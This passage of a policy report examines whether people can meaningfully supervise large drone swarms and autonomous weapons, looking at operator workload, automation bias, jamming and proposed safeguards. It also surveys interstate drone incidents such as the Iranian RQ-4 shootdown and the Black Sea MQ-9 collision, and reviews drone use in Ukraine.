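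That shift may be the trial's most important result for a force that expects jamming, because a failing link gave the commander more work while taking away control. A one-way drone would cover almost 13 kilometres of the strait in four minutes and 15 seconds.

The workload figures should also be read with caution. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so ordinary soldiers would probably find it harder. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model, although watching the swarm was a large part of the job. The noise meter failed on every shift, and they filled the gaps with random values based on the readings they had. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and passed on instructions. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*,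 Adams described the work as a first step and not "a final solution".

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second OFFSET system, which aimed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles. *FleetScape* (2026) used fan-out to choose the fleet size for a study of inspection drones. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were quick take-offs, but replanning a route took 51 seconds and taking manual control took 38. These times imply a fan-out of roughly ten. The tenfold difference from OFFSET comes largely from how often a person had to deal with an individual machine.

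### Steering a swarm and judging a strike

One order to search a building can occupy 20 robots, and a poor order usually wastes only time and batteries. But 60 strikes on different vessels need 60 separate judgments. However well the drones flew, those judgments would take one officer two hours at two minutes each.

The OFFSET robots also had an easy recognition task. Printed markers stood for enemies, bombs and non-combatants, and a robot that read a marker could look up what it represented, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a landing ship or a car ferry. The commanders were managing movement, which the software could mostly handle, and the trial did not test whether they could also have caught targeting errors.

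One episode came closer to the burden of judging strikes. During a shift that mixed real and simulated drones, a commander had to select only the simulated ones, because launching a real one by mistake could have injured people working nearby. The size of the swarm had not changed, but the commander later told Adams and colleagues of feeling "red lined" in such situations.

A sudden, large increase in a swarm's size can make even watching it harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones and asked them to name the colour of the one that vanished in each clip. Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell below the level for a constant-size swarm when eight drones were added, and improved when eight were removed. After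 small reductions, volunteers still felt some of the strain of watching the larger swarm.

The researchers report these as patterns in the averages, without significance tests, and a real control system could flag a missing drone automatically. But jamming could produce much bigger jumps than eight. If a link returns after ten minutes and 60 drones reappear on the display at once, the officer has to work out what each one has been doing.

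### Pilots with uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is testing teams with far fewer machines per person. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled one of them, a YFQ-44A, in flight for the first time, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. According to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, the pilot acted as a "quarterback", giving high-level directives and leaving the flying to the drone.

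In November, several of the uncrewed jets flew in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range, using software from Shield AI. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes this as another first. Four of the aircraft have since been taking part in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

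These flights are good evidence that the software can hold a formation and that a pilot can pass orders to it, but weak evidence of how many drones a pilot could supervise in a fight. Estimating that number would require measurements of missed requests and wrong decisions under pressure. Suppose a pilot can spare 12 seconds of each minute from flying, and each drone needs a 15-second decision every five minutes. The pilot then has time for four drones. If each drone needs a decision every minute in combat, the pilot does not have time for even one.

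A fighter pilot flying near the drones should have a stronger link to them than a command post 100 kilometres away, which makes jamming harder. But this arrangement needs a crewed fighter for every handful of drones, so it cannot be used to supervise tens of thousands of cheap ones.

### Accepting the machine's answer

A supervisor with enough time may still approve whatever the software suggests. Horowitz and Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers.

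People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators worse by leading them to trust the algorithm too much. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so something else about the well-informed may explain their better judgment. The participants were also members of the public who were not operating weapons. Time pressure makes automation bias worse, according to research that ARI cites on decision aids in urgent situations.

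Most of Cummings and Mitchell's participants were serving officers or in officer training, and they had a different problem with automated advice. One version of the software flagged busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. The people using it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones that needed attention, and they struggled to control even four. Each suggestion did fix a local conflict, although it sometimes created another.

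Software also influences a decision before the supervisor sees anything. Annett and Giordano argue that ranking and filtering information narrows a person's independent judgment. An officer who sees only the ten most suspicious of 400 vessels can reject any of the ten, but cannot notice that the real landing ship is ranked 40th. They add that if the same data system reports the results, commanders may infer success without observing it. The system could then record a sunk ferry as a destroyed landing ship, and the officer would trust the software more the next time.

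### Remedies and what they cost

Designers and commanders can give a supervisor fewer decisions, limit the damage from a bad decision, or improve the supervisor's chance of deciding correctly. Each remedy has a military drawback, and jamming affects them very differently.

| Remedy | Main military cost | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Approve groups of targets | Drones cannot attack targets that appear after approval | Works if approval comes before launch and the drones can recognise the group |
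| Limit area and time | Enemies outside the limits escape | Works if the drone knows where it is |
| Abort when the link fails | The enemy can stop an attack by jamming it | Prevents wrongful attacks, but intended ones too |
| Force a delay | Slower response, most serious in missile defence | Fails if silence counts as consent |
| Train supervisors better | Officers' time, and drones used up in practice | Improves choices before launch only |

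Approving groups fits the OFFSET results best, because the commanders handled orders to groups well but struggled to choose single machines. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes studying a flotilla of five landing ships and then assigns 50 drones to it. The officer has spent only 12 seconds per drone but two minutes on each ship, and it is the ships that need judging. However, if the officer misidentifies one ship, ten drones will now go to it. The ships may also scatter before the drones arrive, like the tank formation in Just Security's example.

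The main argument for limiting the area and time of a weapon's search is that it would meet fewer ambiguous contacts and so make fewer mistakes. If it meets such contacts at a steady rate, cutting its search from 150 minutes, roughly the Harpy's endurance, to 10 reduces the expected number of mistakes by 93 per cent. The time limit is very hard to jam because a clock needs no radio. The area limit is easier to disrupt, because a false satellite-navigation signal could shift the area of sea the drone searches by several kilometres, perhaps onto a ferry route. Commanders would also need more drones, since many would reach their time limit without finding a target.

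Requiring drones to abort when they lose contact with their operators is the surest protection against an unsupervised mistake, but it also reduces military effectiveness the most. If jamming cuts off 800 of 1,000 drones, only 200 continue, and the neighbour learns that jamming is its best defence. Some one-way drones would have to ditch in the sea. Links also fail without enemy interference, as they did in the OFFSET trials whenever a robot lost its line of sight to the base station. A milder rule, like the Pentagon's 2012 requirement, would let a disconnected drone attack only targets that an officer had already approved.

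ARI proposes that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defensive systems. The group argues that people learn almost nothing useful about a situation in under three seconds and gain little more after about seven. One of its two main sources for this claim is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Most adults are used to reading a road, so deciding whether a distant ship is hostile may well take longer.

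A five-second delay would barely hinder an anti-ship drone, which flies only 250 metres in that time. But the delay may also bring little benefit. If 60 requests arrive together and all the countdowns run at once, the officer has an average of a twelfth of a second for each. To avoid this, the rule would have to guarantee five seconds of a person's attention per target, a much stricter requirement. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still fired. Patriot is one of ARI's main examples, but it might fall under the proposed exclusion because it is a missile defence system.

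In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Under this rule, jamming the objection has the same effect as approval. If the weapon instead needs an order to fire, jamming prevents the attack, and the delay is as great a military disadvantage as an abort rule.

Training can improve the judgments that the other remedies leave to supervisors. Perkins and colleagues' results suggest that supervisors should practise until they can estimate how long a drone can operate unattended. Horowitz and Kahn's study suggests teaching them well beyond the basics of AI. Exercises would need to include wrong recommendations and failing links, since operators who see only correct recommendations have no reason to question them. With attritable drones, the difficulty is keeping the training up to date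 as the software changes.

Commanders can combine these measures. An officer might approve five ships as targets, limit the drones to a box of sea for 20 minutes, and order any drone that loses contact to attack one of those five or ditch. The neighbour could then protect the rest of its fleet by jamming, and might save the five by steering them among the ferries. A state that accepts these limits protects its neighbour's civilians but gives up some of the denial for which it bought the drones.

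## Incidents between states involving uncrewed craft

Governments have already had to decide how to respond when a rival shot down, seized or rammed one of their drones. The table lists some of the best-known incidents. None led to war, although President Trump said that in June 2019 the United States came within ten minutes of bombing Iran.

| Incident | People in danger | Main response |
|---|---|---|
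| Turkey shoots down a suspected Russian drone, October 2015 | None known | None in public |
| Turkey shoots down a crewed Russian jet, November 2015 | The crew and their rescuers; two Russians died | Russia sends air defences to Syria and bombs Turkish-backed rebels |
| China takes a US underwater glider, December 2016 | None | US protest; China gives it back |
| Iran shoots down a US RQ-4, June 2019 | None aboard, but perhaps 150 Iranians in the planned reprisal | US strike called off; sanctions |
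| A Russian jet hits a US MQ-9, March 2023 | The Russian pilot | US protest and a call between defence chiefs |
| Russian drones enter Poland, September 2025 | People living under the flight paths | Shootdowns, NATO consultations and a new air-defence mission |

### A drone and a jet on the Turkish border

The two Turkish cases are close to a natural experiment because the same two states clashed near the same border less than six weeks apart. On 16 October 2015, Turkey shot down a small drone that had entered its airspace. On 24 November, Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber. Turkey said the crew had ignored ten warnings in five minutes, while Russia said the aircraft had never left Syria, according to Fortune (2015).

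Syrian rebels killed one of the Su-24's crew, and a Russian marine died in the rescue attempt. Russia announced that it would send S-400 air-defence missiles to its base in Syria and resume fighter escorts for its bombers, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Security Update* (2015). Lin-Greenberg notes that Russia also bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, whereas it had publicly ignored the loss of the drone.

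The contrast fits the experimental evidence for restraint, but the jet differed from the drone in more than having a crew. It was much larger and more valuable, and it was lost after the drone. Russia also did not need to admit that it had lost a drone. RUSI's *Of Falcons and Fencers* describes the drone as of "unknown nationality", though suspected to be Russian. Even after the deaths, Russia attacked Turkey's allies and not Turkey.

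### The strike on Iran that Trump called off

Early on 20 June 2019 an Iranian missile destroyed an RQ-4, an American surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's Permanent Mission to the United Nations stated in its *Letter dated 20 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative* (2019) that the drone had switched off its identification equipment, ignored repeated radio warnings and entered Iranian airspace. The American commander responsible for air operations in the region said the drone had been about 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast. Territorial waters extend about 22 kilometres, so by his account it was outside them. Each government published a map to support its version.

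Iran claimed to have acted in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which concerns armed attacks, but in its letter it alleged only that the drone was spying.

The planned American reprisal would have hit radar and missile sites. Trump said he cancelled it after a general estimated that 150 people would die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of a drone. In remarks collected by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), he said a person on board "would have made a big, big difference". This is the clearest public case of a leader giving the reason that Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts.

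The casualty estimate may not have been the only reason Trump called off the strike on Iran. An American official said that planes were already in the air, but Trump said they were not. Shear, Cooper and Schmitt wrote in *Trump Stopped Strike on Iran Because It Was ‘Not Proportionate’* that it was unclear why he would have received the estimate so late. Iranian officials said he had sent a message through Oman warning of an attack and asking for talks, according to The Algemeiner's *Trump Says He Aborted Retaliatory Strike to Spare Iranian Lives*. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo denied this. If the message was real, Trump may have been using the threat to bargain.

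Trump also suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had fired by mistake, and Vice President Mike Pence doubted that Iran's top leaders had authorised the attack. But Hossein Salami, the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said the shootdown sent America a clear message. A president who does not want to retaliate can evidently blame a reckless subordinate even when the other side claims credit for the attack.

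Another Iranian commander said that his forces had spared an American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people on board. He had an obvious interest in sounding restrained, but his claim is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's finding that officers are more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft. Targeting a drone may have made the attack less dangerous, but Iran might not have attacked at all if its only option had been a crewed aircraft.

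Two weeks before the loss of the RQ-4, Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down an American MQ-9, with Iranian help according to Washington. Iran had also fired at another MQ-9 on 13 June and missed. The United States tolerated those attacks but nearly went to war over the RQ-4. This fits the expectation that restraint weakens as losses mount, although the RQ-4 was also far more expensive than an MQ-9.

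### A collision over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. According to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), they dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times before one of them struck its propeller. The drone's operators had to bring it down in the sea. The collision also nearly brought down the Russian jet, whose pilot was the only person in immediate danger.

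Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone. It also accused the United States of ignoring Russian flight restrictions imposed over the Black Sea because of the war in Ukraine, and promised to "respond in kind" to provocations, RFE/RL reported. The United States did not accept that Russia could close international airspace.

American officials believed that senior Russians had approved the harassment, but they did not know whether the pilot meant to hit the drone, according to Michigan Public (2023). Moscow could have ordered a dangerous manoeuvre that the pilot then misjudged. In that case the harassment was deliberate and the crash accidental, so whether Russia intended each of them is a separate question.

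The United States summoned the Russian ambassador and released video from the downed MQ-9 Reaper drone. The National's *US and Russia race to respond to downed MQ-9 Reaper drone* (2023) quotes John Kirby, a White House spokesman, summing up the message to the ambassador as "Don't do this again." PBS's *Defense Secretary Austin, Gen. Milley say U.S. has resumed contact with Russia* (2023) reports that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke to his Russian counterpart for the first time since October and said that American flights would continue.

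Russia said it would try to recover the wreckage, which lay in water perhaps 1,500 metres deep. Daily Sabah reported that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was confident that "whatever was of value is no longer of value" because the Americans had taken steps to protect sensitive information. Washington had no urgent reason to send ships into the area, since there was no pilot to rescue and little sensitive information left to recover.

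### Taking a craft out of the water

A navy can seize a small underwater or surface drone without firing at it. On 15 December 2016, the American survey ship USNS Bowditch was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese submarine-rescue ship launched a small boat and took one, according to Cronk, writing for the Pentagon's news service. The glider had just finished a pre-programmed route. It measured water temperature and salinity, which affect how sound travels and therefore how easily a navy can find submarines.

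China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device that might endanger passing ships. The explanation is hard to believe, because the Bowditch was there to collect the glider. An American official also told The Maritime Executive that the glider was marked in English as US property that must not be removed from the water.

The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel". Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, warships and ships used only for non-commercial government service are immune on the high seas from the jurisdiction of other states. A foreign navy may not seize them in peacetime. But the convention does not define a ship, and its definition of a warship requires a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. A government that has seized an uncrewed craft can argue that it is too small to be a ship, or that it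 cannot be a warship because it has no crew. The owner can reply that the operators ashore are the crew.

Even if the glider is not a vessel, China had no right to it, because it was U.S. government equipment that the United States had not abandoned. Fravel (2016), in *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone*, considered the seizure unlawful and purely political. The seizure took place outside the "nine-dash line" that marks China's broad claim in the South China Sea, and China did not assert jurisdiction over the area.

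China returned the glider to an American destroyer within five days. Fravel took the quick and fairly amicable return as a sign that China's top leaders might not have approved the seizure, but he thought the seizure showed a willingness to challenge the US Navy, whoever had ordered it.

Seizing an uncrewed craft is tempting because there is no crew to resist, be hurt or be captured. The captor may also learn something from the equipment. Mönch noted speculation that China might reverse-engineer the glider, but it used commercial technology and cost about $150,000, so there may have been little to learn from it. The captor can also return a seized craft, but not a sunk one, if the owner reacts more strongly than expected.

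In 2022 Iranian vessels also took hold of American Saildrone surface drones twice in less than a week, first in the Persian Gulf and then in the Red Sea. They released the drones within about a day, after US Navy ships intervened. Like China, Iran cited the safety of shipping.

An owner may also be reluctant to claim a captured craft. Underwater vehicles passing through another state's territorial waters must travel on the surface and show their flag, so a government that demands the return of a spy drone found submerged near a foreign beach comes close to admitting a violation. In 2024 the Philippines recovered a suspected Chinese underwater surveillance drone, pictured in The Maritime Executive's *China's Unconventional Naval Warfare Capabilities are Evolving*. The article argues that China's undersea drones, research ships and fishing boats can build up pressure while seeming merely inconvenient.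 Unclear ownership makes this easier, but to preserve it China may have to give up any drone that somebody finds.

### Stray drones over Poland and the Baltic states

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russia attacked Ukraine with 415 drones, according to Ukrainian air force figures reported by The Insider. Some flew on into Poland. Prime Minister Donald Tusk first told parliament that 19 had entered and that air defences had shot down four (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that 21 entered and at least three were shot down. *Poland Closes Investigation Into Russian Drone Intrusions* (Militarnyi, 2026) puts the number that entered at more than 30. Most were unarmed Gerbera decoys.

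The most conspicuous damage was in the village of Wyryki, where a defending F-16 trying to shoot down a drone hit a house with a missile. Early reports wrongly blamed an explosive charge carried by a drone.

Russia denied targeting Poland and implied that its drones could not fly that far, but the wreckage showed that they could. Belarus's chief of the general staff said that Russian and Ukrainian jamming had sent the drones off course. He also said that his forces had shot some of the drones down and exchanged information with Poland. Poland's foreign minister thought Moscow was testing NATO. Tusk told parliament that Poland was closer to military conflict with Russia than at any time since the Second World War.

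Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, and the alliance announced a new air-defence mission, Eastern Sentry, two days after the incursion. NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte called the incursion reckless whether or not Russia had intended it. This position let the allies strengthen their defences without having to prove Russia's intent.

A year after the drones entered Poland, nobody had publicly proved that the incursion was deliberate. Polish prosecutors traced the drones to mobile launchers in three Russian regions and in occupied Ukraine, but could not establish who had controlled them or ordered them into Poland. They closed the case, according to PCh24.pl's *Zeszłoroczny atak dronów niewyjaśniony. Prokuratura umorzyła śledztwo* (2026). The number of drones does not prove intent, because jamming could have misled many identical receivers at once. Some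 of the drones contained SIM cards from Polish mobile networks, which are harder to explain as an accident. But the prosecutors have not disclosed how the cards got there, and most of the file is secret.

Similar incidents became common in 2026, and some of the drones came from a friendly country. In May a Romanian F-16 on NATO's air-policing mission shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. In June a French Rafale shot down a drone over Latvia, and the Latvian government blamed Russian electronic warfare for the incursion. *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace* (Sytas and Laizans, 2026) reports that NATO's command made the final decision to fire. When Moldova found pieces of a Ukrainian drone in a field the same day, it too blamed Russia, because Russia had started the war. Governments therefore judged these incidents by their relations with each country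 as well as by who owned the drone. A Russian drone on the same course would probably have caused much more alarm.

In August a NATO fighter shot down a drone over Romania that an alliance spokesman said appeared to be Russian, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Suspected Russian drone shot down in NATO airspace in Romania*. On 15 September NATO jets shot down a drone carrying explosives over Lithuania. It had probably come from Belarus and spent about 30 minutes in Lithuanian airspace, according to ABC News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). Officials did not immediately say whose it was. In November fighters tried twice to shoot down another drone over Lithuania but failed, Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reports. Four drones and dozens of suspected balloons approached from Belarus that night.

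### Chinese flights near Taiwan and Japan

On 17 January 2026 a Chinese reconnaissance drone flew over Pratas, a small island in the South China Sea that Taiwan holds. According to Taiwan Security Monitor, this was the first time Taiwan had publicly reported a Chinese military aircraft in its airspace. Taiwanese forces issued radio warnings at 5.41 a.m., the drone entered the airspace by 5.44 and it had left by 5.48. Arab News' *Taiwan says Chinese drone made ‘provocative’ flight over South China Sea island* (2026) instead reports that it was over the island for eight minutes. By either account, officers had only a few minutes to respond.

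Taiwan called the flight "provocative and irresponsible". The Chinese military, in a statement quoted by Yang, called it routine, lawful training around "China's Dongsha Island", using China's name for Pratas. An accurate flight record could in principle have settled the disagreement between Washington and Tehran over where the RQ-4 was, but it could not settle this dispute, which turns on who owns Pratas.

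The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that China was probably testing Taiwan's response to an airspace violation without risking unwanted escalation. Pratas suits such a test because it has a small garrison and no permanent civilian population. If Taiwan does nothing, China gains a precedent for flying there. If Taiwan shoots down the drone, China loses no pilot and can accuse Taiwan of firing first.

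Japan's defence ministry detected 30 drones near Japan that it believed to be Chinese in the year to March 2025, more than the 26 it had detected in the previous 11 years combined (The Japan Times, 2025). Seventeen of the 30 flew between Taiwan and Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island (The Diplomat, 2025). A ministry official thought that China might have moved from trial flights to full operations. The ministry reported that flights through this gap became even more frequent in the following six months (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025).

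Some flights coincide with political disputes. Japan scrambled aircraft on 24 November 2025 when a suspected Chinese drone passed Yonaguni, where Tokyo plans to station missiles. The two governments had been quarrelling for weeks, according to Arab News' *Japan scrambles aircraft over suspected China drone near Taiwan* (2025). The flight may have been a signal, but such flights are now frequent enough that some will occur during a dispute by chance.

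These encounters put only Japanese pilots at risk and have stayed calm so far. One of the more alarming encounters of that fiscal year involved crews on both sides. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026) reports that Chinese J-15 fighters intermittently directed radar at Japanese F-15s. Pilots may take this as preparation to fire. Drones have added to the number of encounters near Japan, but they have not replaced the crewed flights that are more likely to lead to deaths.

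### Losses that nobody announces

Most of the drone losses in these cases ended with a protest, sanctions, extra defences or silence. That is evidence of restraint, but published cases are a poor basis for estimating how often states show restraint, because governments can keep quiet about lost drones. In an invented example, rivals destroy 100 drones and 5 of these losses lead to military retaliation. If all 5 become public but only 20 of the other 95 do, retaliation follows 5 of the 25 published losses, or 20 per cent, although the true rate is 5 per cent.

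Secrecy can also make the record look too peaceful. A government may retaliate covertly, for example by disabling a computer network, and leave outsiders thinking it did nothing. So the true rate of retaliation could be higher or lower than the rate in published cases.

It can also be hard to tell whether an incident was deliberate. Investigators could not establish who sent the drones into Poland, and American officials did not know whether the Russian pilot meant to hit the MQ-9. A researcher classifying either incident as accidental or deliberate would have to guess. Leaders have to guess too, but doubt sometimes gives them a reason to hold back, as Trump's remarks about a reckless officer suggest.

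### More craft, and armed ones

The RQ-4 and the glider were unarmed. The MQ-9 can carry missiles, but it did not fire when the Russian jets harassed it. None of the craft in the main cases is known to have chosen a target by itself. There were few enough of them for senior officials to deal with each loss individually. Trump had most of a day to consider his response to Iran, and two defence chiefs discussed the loss of one MQ-9 by telephone.

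A large drone force would make that kind of attention impossible. If 200 drones each approached a rival's forces once a day, they would have 73,000 encounters a year. If one in 10,000 ended in a collision or shootdown, that would mean about seven incidents a year, and many more during a crisis. Governments would probably leave most of them to local officers with standing rules. Delegating these decisions could prevent some overreactions, because officers would get used to losing drones, but presidents would lose the chance to ask how many people a reprisal would kill before it was carried out.

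Seizing armed craft would be much more dangerous. The Chinese sailors who took the glider approached it in a small boat and were unharmed. An armed drone boat programmed to defend itself might have killed them, as might a craft that destroyed itself to protect its software while they were lifting it aboard. The Chinese government would then have had to answer for their deaths, and returning the drone could not have settled the dispute. Navies could reduce this danger by forbidding their drones to use force against boarders, but they would then lose some drones to seizure.

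An armed drone that strays because of jamming is more dangerous than a decoy. Poland could treat wreckage in fields as only a provocation because nobody died. Thirty armed drones that selected their own targets might have killed people in several towns before officials knew whether Russia had sent them deliberately.

An owner's explanation would also become harder to judge. After the Black Sea collision, the United States could publish video of the Russian jets approaching. For an autonomous boat, the relevant evidence would include its instructions, software version and sensor records, which its owner would want to keep secret from a rival. Blaming a software fault might help both governments avoid retaliation after a real accident, but a government that had ordered the attack could use the same excuse.

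## Mass use in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Armed forces in Ukraine lose so many drones that no president or defence minister could consider each loss, and commanders treat a lost drone much like a fired shell. The war there, and the one the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, provide evidence about how well cheap drones perform against an enemy trying to stop them and how much control people keep over attacks on this scale.

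### How many drones

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and wanted to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Six weeks earlier, a senior defence official had put the figure at four million (Korshak, 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*). The 10 million figure may include factory capacity that nobody has yet paid to use.

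Ukraine would need eight days at Zelensky's rate, or 19 at the official's, to make the 208,200 attack drones that Taiwan's June plan spread over six years. But most Ukrainian drones are small and short-range. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts production of long-range drones at about 300 a day in August, with a target of 1,000. At the August rate, Ukraine would make roughly 110,000 a year, or 1 per cent of Zelensky's total.

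Ukraine's defence ministry procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones by October 2026 as in the same period of 2025, and deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. The headline uses the figures more loosely than the ministry does, treating deliveries to one agency as national production.

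CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 and 400 Lancet attack drones in September 2025. Volunteers built the first Molniyas in garages from foam and plywood for about $300 each. Even if every Molniya-2 had cost $5,000, the price of a version with better cameras and a satellite link, the month's launches would have cost $11 million. The Lancets, at about $50,000 each, would have cost $20 million. These figures cover launches, not hits, so they do not show which drone destroyed more.

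Cheap drones have made it extremely dangerous to move vehicles or groups of soldiers near the front line, but they have not given either army a decisive victory.

### Jamming and two ways round it

A radio-controlled drone is most likely to lose its link near the end of its flight, when it drops low and approaches the jammers around its target. The Molniya's designers therefore automated the last part of the attack. The operator locks on to a target on the screen. An onboard computer then follows a moving object that stands out from its background and corrects the drone's course. If the link fails, the drone completes the attack without the operator.

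The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target. But CSIS notes that the software does not recognise what it is following. If an army truck passed behind a bus, the lock might shift to the bus, and an operator with no link to the weapon could not see the mistake or stop it.

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming by unreeling a thin glass cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. The pilot can therefore watch the target and change the drone's course until impact. The cable's weight reduces the explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight, and the cable can snag or break. Typical cables run for 10 or 20 kilometres, although longer ones exist, so these drones could not cross the hypothetical 150-kilometre strait. They could still defend a beach against landing craft. At that range, jamming is a weaker argument for full autonomy than the Belfer Center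 suggests, because the cable lets a pilot keep making the decision despite jamming.

Drones still have difficulty finding their own targets. The Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify a target and adapt the software to new surroundings. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer quoted by Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. An enemy can use nets and branches, as well as electronics, against such software.

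### Claims of autonomous attacks

Weapons makers have reasons to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and to deny it to critics. Turkey's STM has denied it for the Kargu-2, saying that a human operator conducts the drone's precision strikes, as Just Security notes. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Libyan government forces had used drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 against supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, but it did not document a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own victim. The case shows that people were worried about such a weapon in Libya, and perhaps that one was present.

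Russian firms have tended to claim more autonomy for their drones than outsiders can find evidence of. Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, including one in which an uncrewed aircraft would direct up to ten smaller drones. CSIS found no evidence that anyone has used these swarms in combat, and Ukrainian soldiers it interviewed had not seen them. ZALA Aero says its Lancet drone has hit fast Ukrainian boats, which might suggest automatic guidance in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied video of a boat strike thought that a person had flown the drone. However, a Lancet operator describes a feature that takes over the last part of an attack when he switches it on, so the drone may be able to guide itself even if it did not do so in that strike.

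The evidence about Russia's V2U drone is stronger. In *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, Hubina (2025) quoted Ukrainian military intelligence, which called independent target selection the V2U's key feature. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated this claim as unconfirmed. According to UNITED24 Media, the early V2U navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground, but an operator could also fly it through a Ukrainian mobile network.

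V2U wreckage recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems, but wreckage recovered in October and November had no modem or any other means of external communication. Nobody could have steered the later drones or called them off. A drone without a radio can still fly to coordinates set before launch, so the missing modems alone do not prove that these drones chose their targets. But they carried a powerful computer, and CSIS reports that their software includes a neural network trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

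In the most detailed account of an attack, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as evidence that the group made its own decision. But the drones recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have directed the attack. CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but says this is an inference.

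CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and the modems missing from V2U drones make this claim considerably more convincing than the one about Libya. A record of a V2U without a modem choosing between possible targets would confirm it. CSIS adds that Russia has kept developing and using the drone despite civilian casualties, so fear of mistakes has evidently not stopped it.

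### Cheap boats in the Black Sea

Ukraine began the war with almost no navy, and Russia's Black Sea Fleet could blockade its ports and threaten a landing near Odesa. Two years later, Russia had moved most of the fleet's larger warships out of Sevastopol, its main base in Crimea, and merchant ships were again sailing to Ukrainian ports without Russia's permission. Ukraine said in early 2024 that it had disabled about a third of the fleet.

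This is the clearest case of denial by cheap boats, but a selection of the main losses shows that missiles caused much of the damage.

| Date | Russian ship | Ukrainian weapon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Cruiser Moskva, sunk | Neptune anti-ship missiles |
| September 2023 | Landing ship Minsk and submarine Rostov-on-Don, badly damaged in dry dock | Cruise missiles |
| December 2023 | Landing ship Novocherkassk, destroyed in port | Air-launched cruise missiles |
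| 1 February 2024 | Missile corvette Ivanovets, sunk | Drone boats |
| 14 February 2024 | Landing ship Tsezar Kunikov, sunk | Drone boats |
| 5 March 2024 | Patrol ship Sergei Kotov, sunk | Drone boats |

Missiles threatened Russian ships in Sevastopol, while drone boats threatened those sailing or anchored outside. Several boats would attack one ship at night, aiming at holes that earlier boats had made in the hull, while operators watched through cameras. Satellites and Western surveillance helped Ukraine find the fleet.

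The boats also depended on satellite communications that Ukraine did not own. In 2022 some of them lost contact near Crimea, where SpaceX had not activated its Starlink service. A private company could therefore determine where a state's drones were able to fight by choosing where to provide coverage.

Russia responded by using helicopters and other aircraft to hunt Ukraine's drone boats. Ukraine then fitted some boats with anti-aircraft missiles and said it had shot down helicopters and fighters. The campaign denied Russia the use of much of the sea, but Russian ships have continued to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine from farther away.

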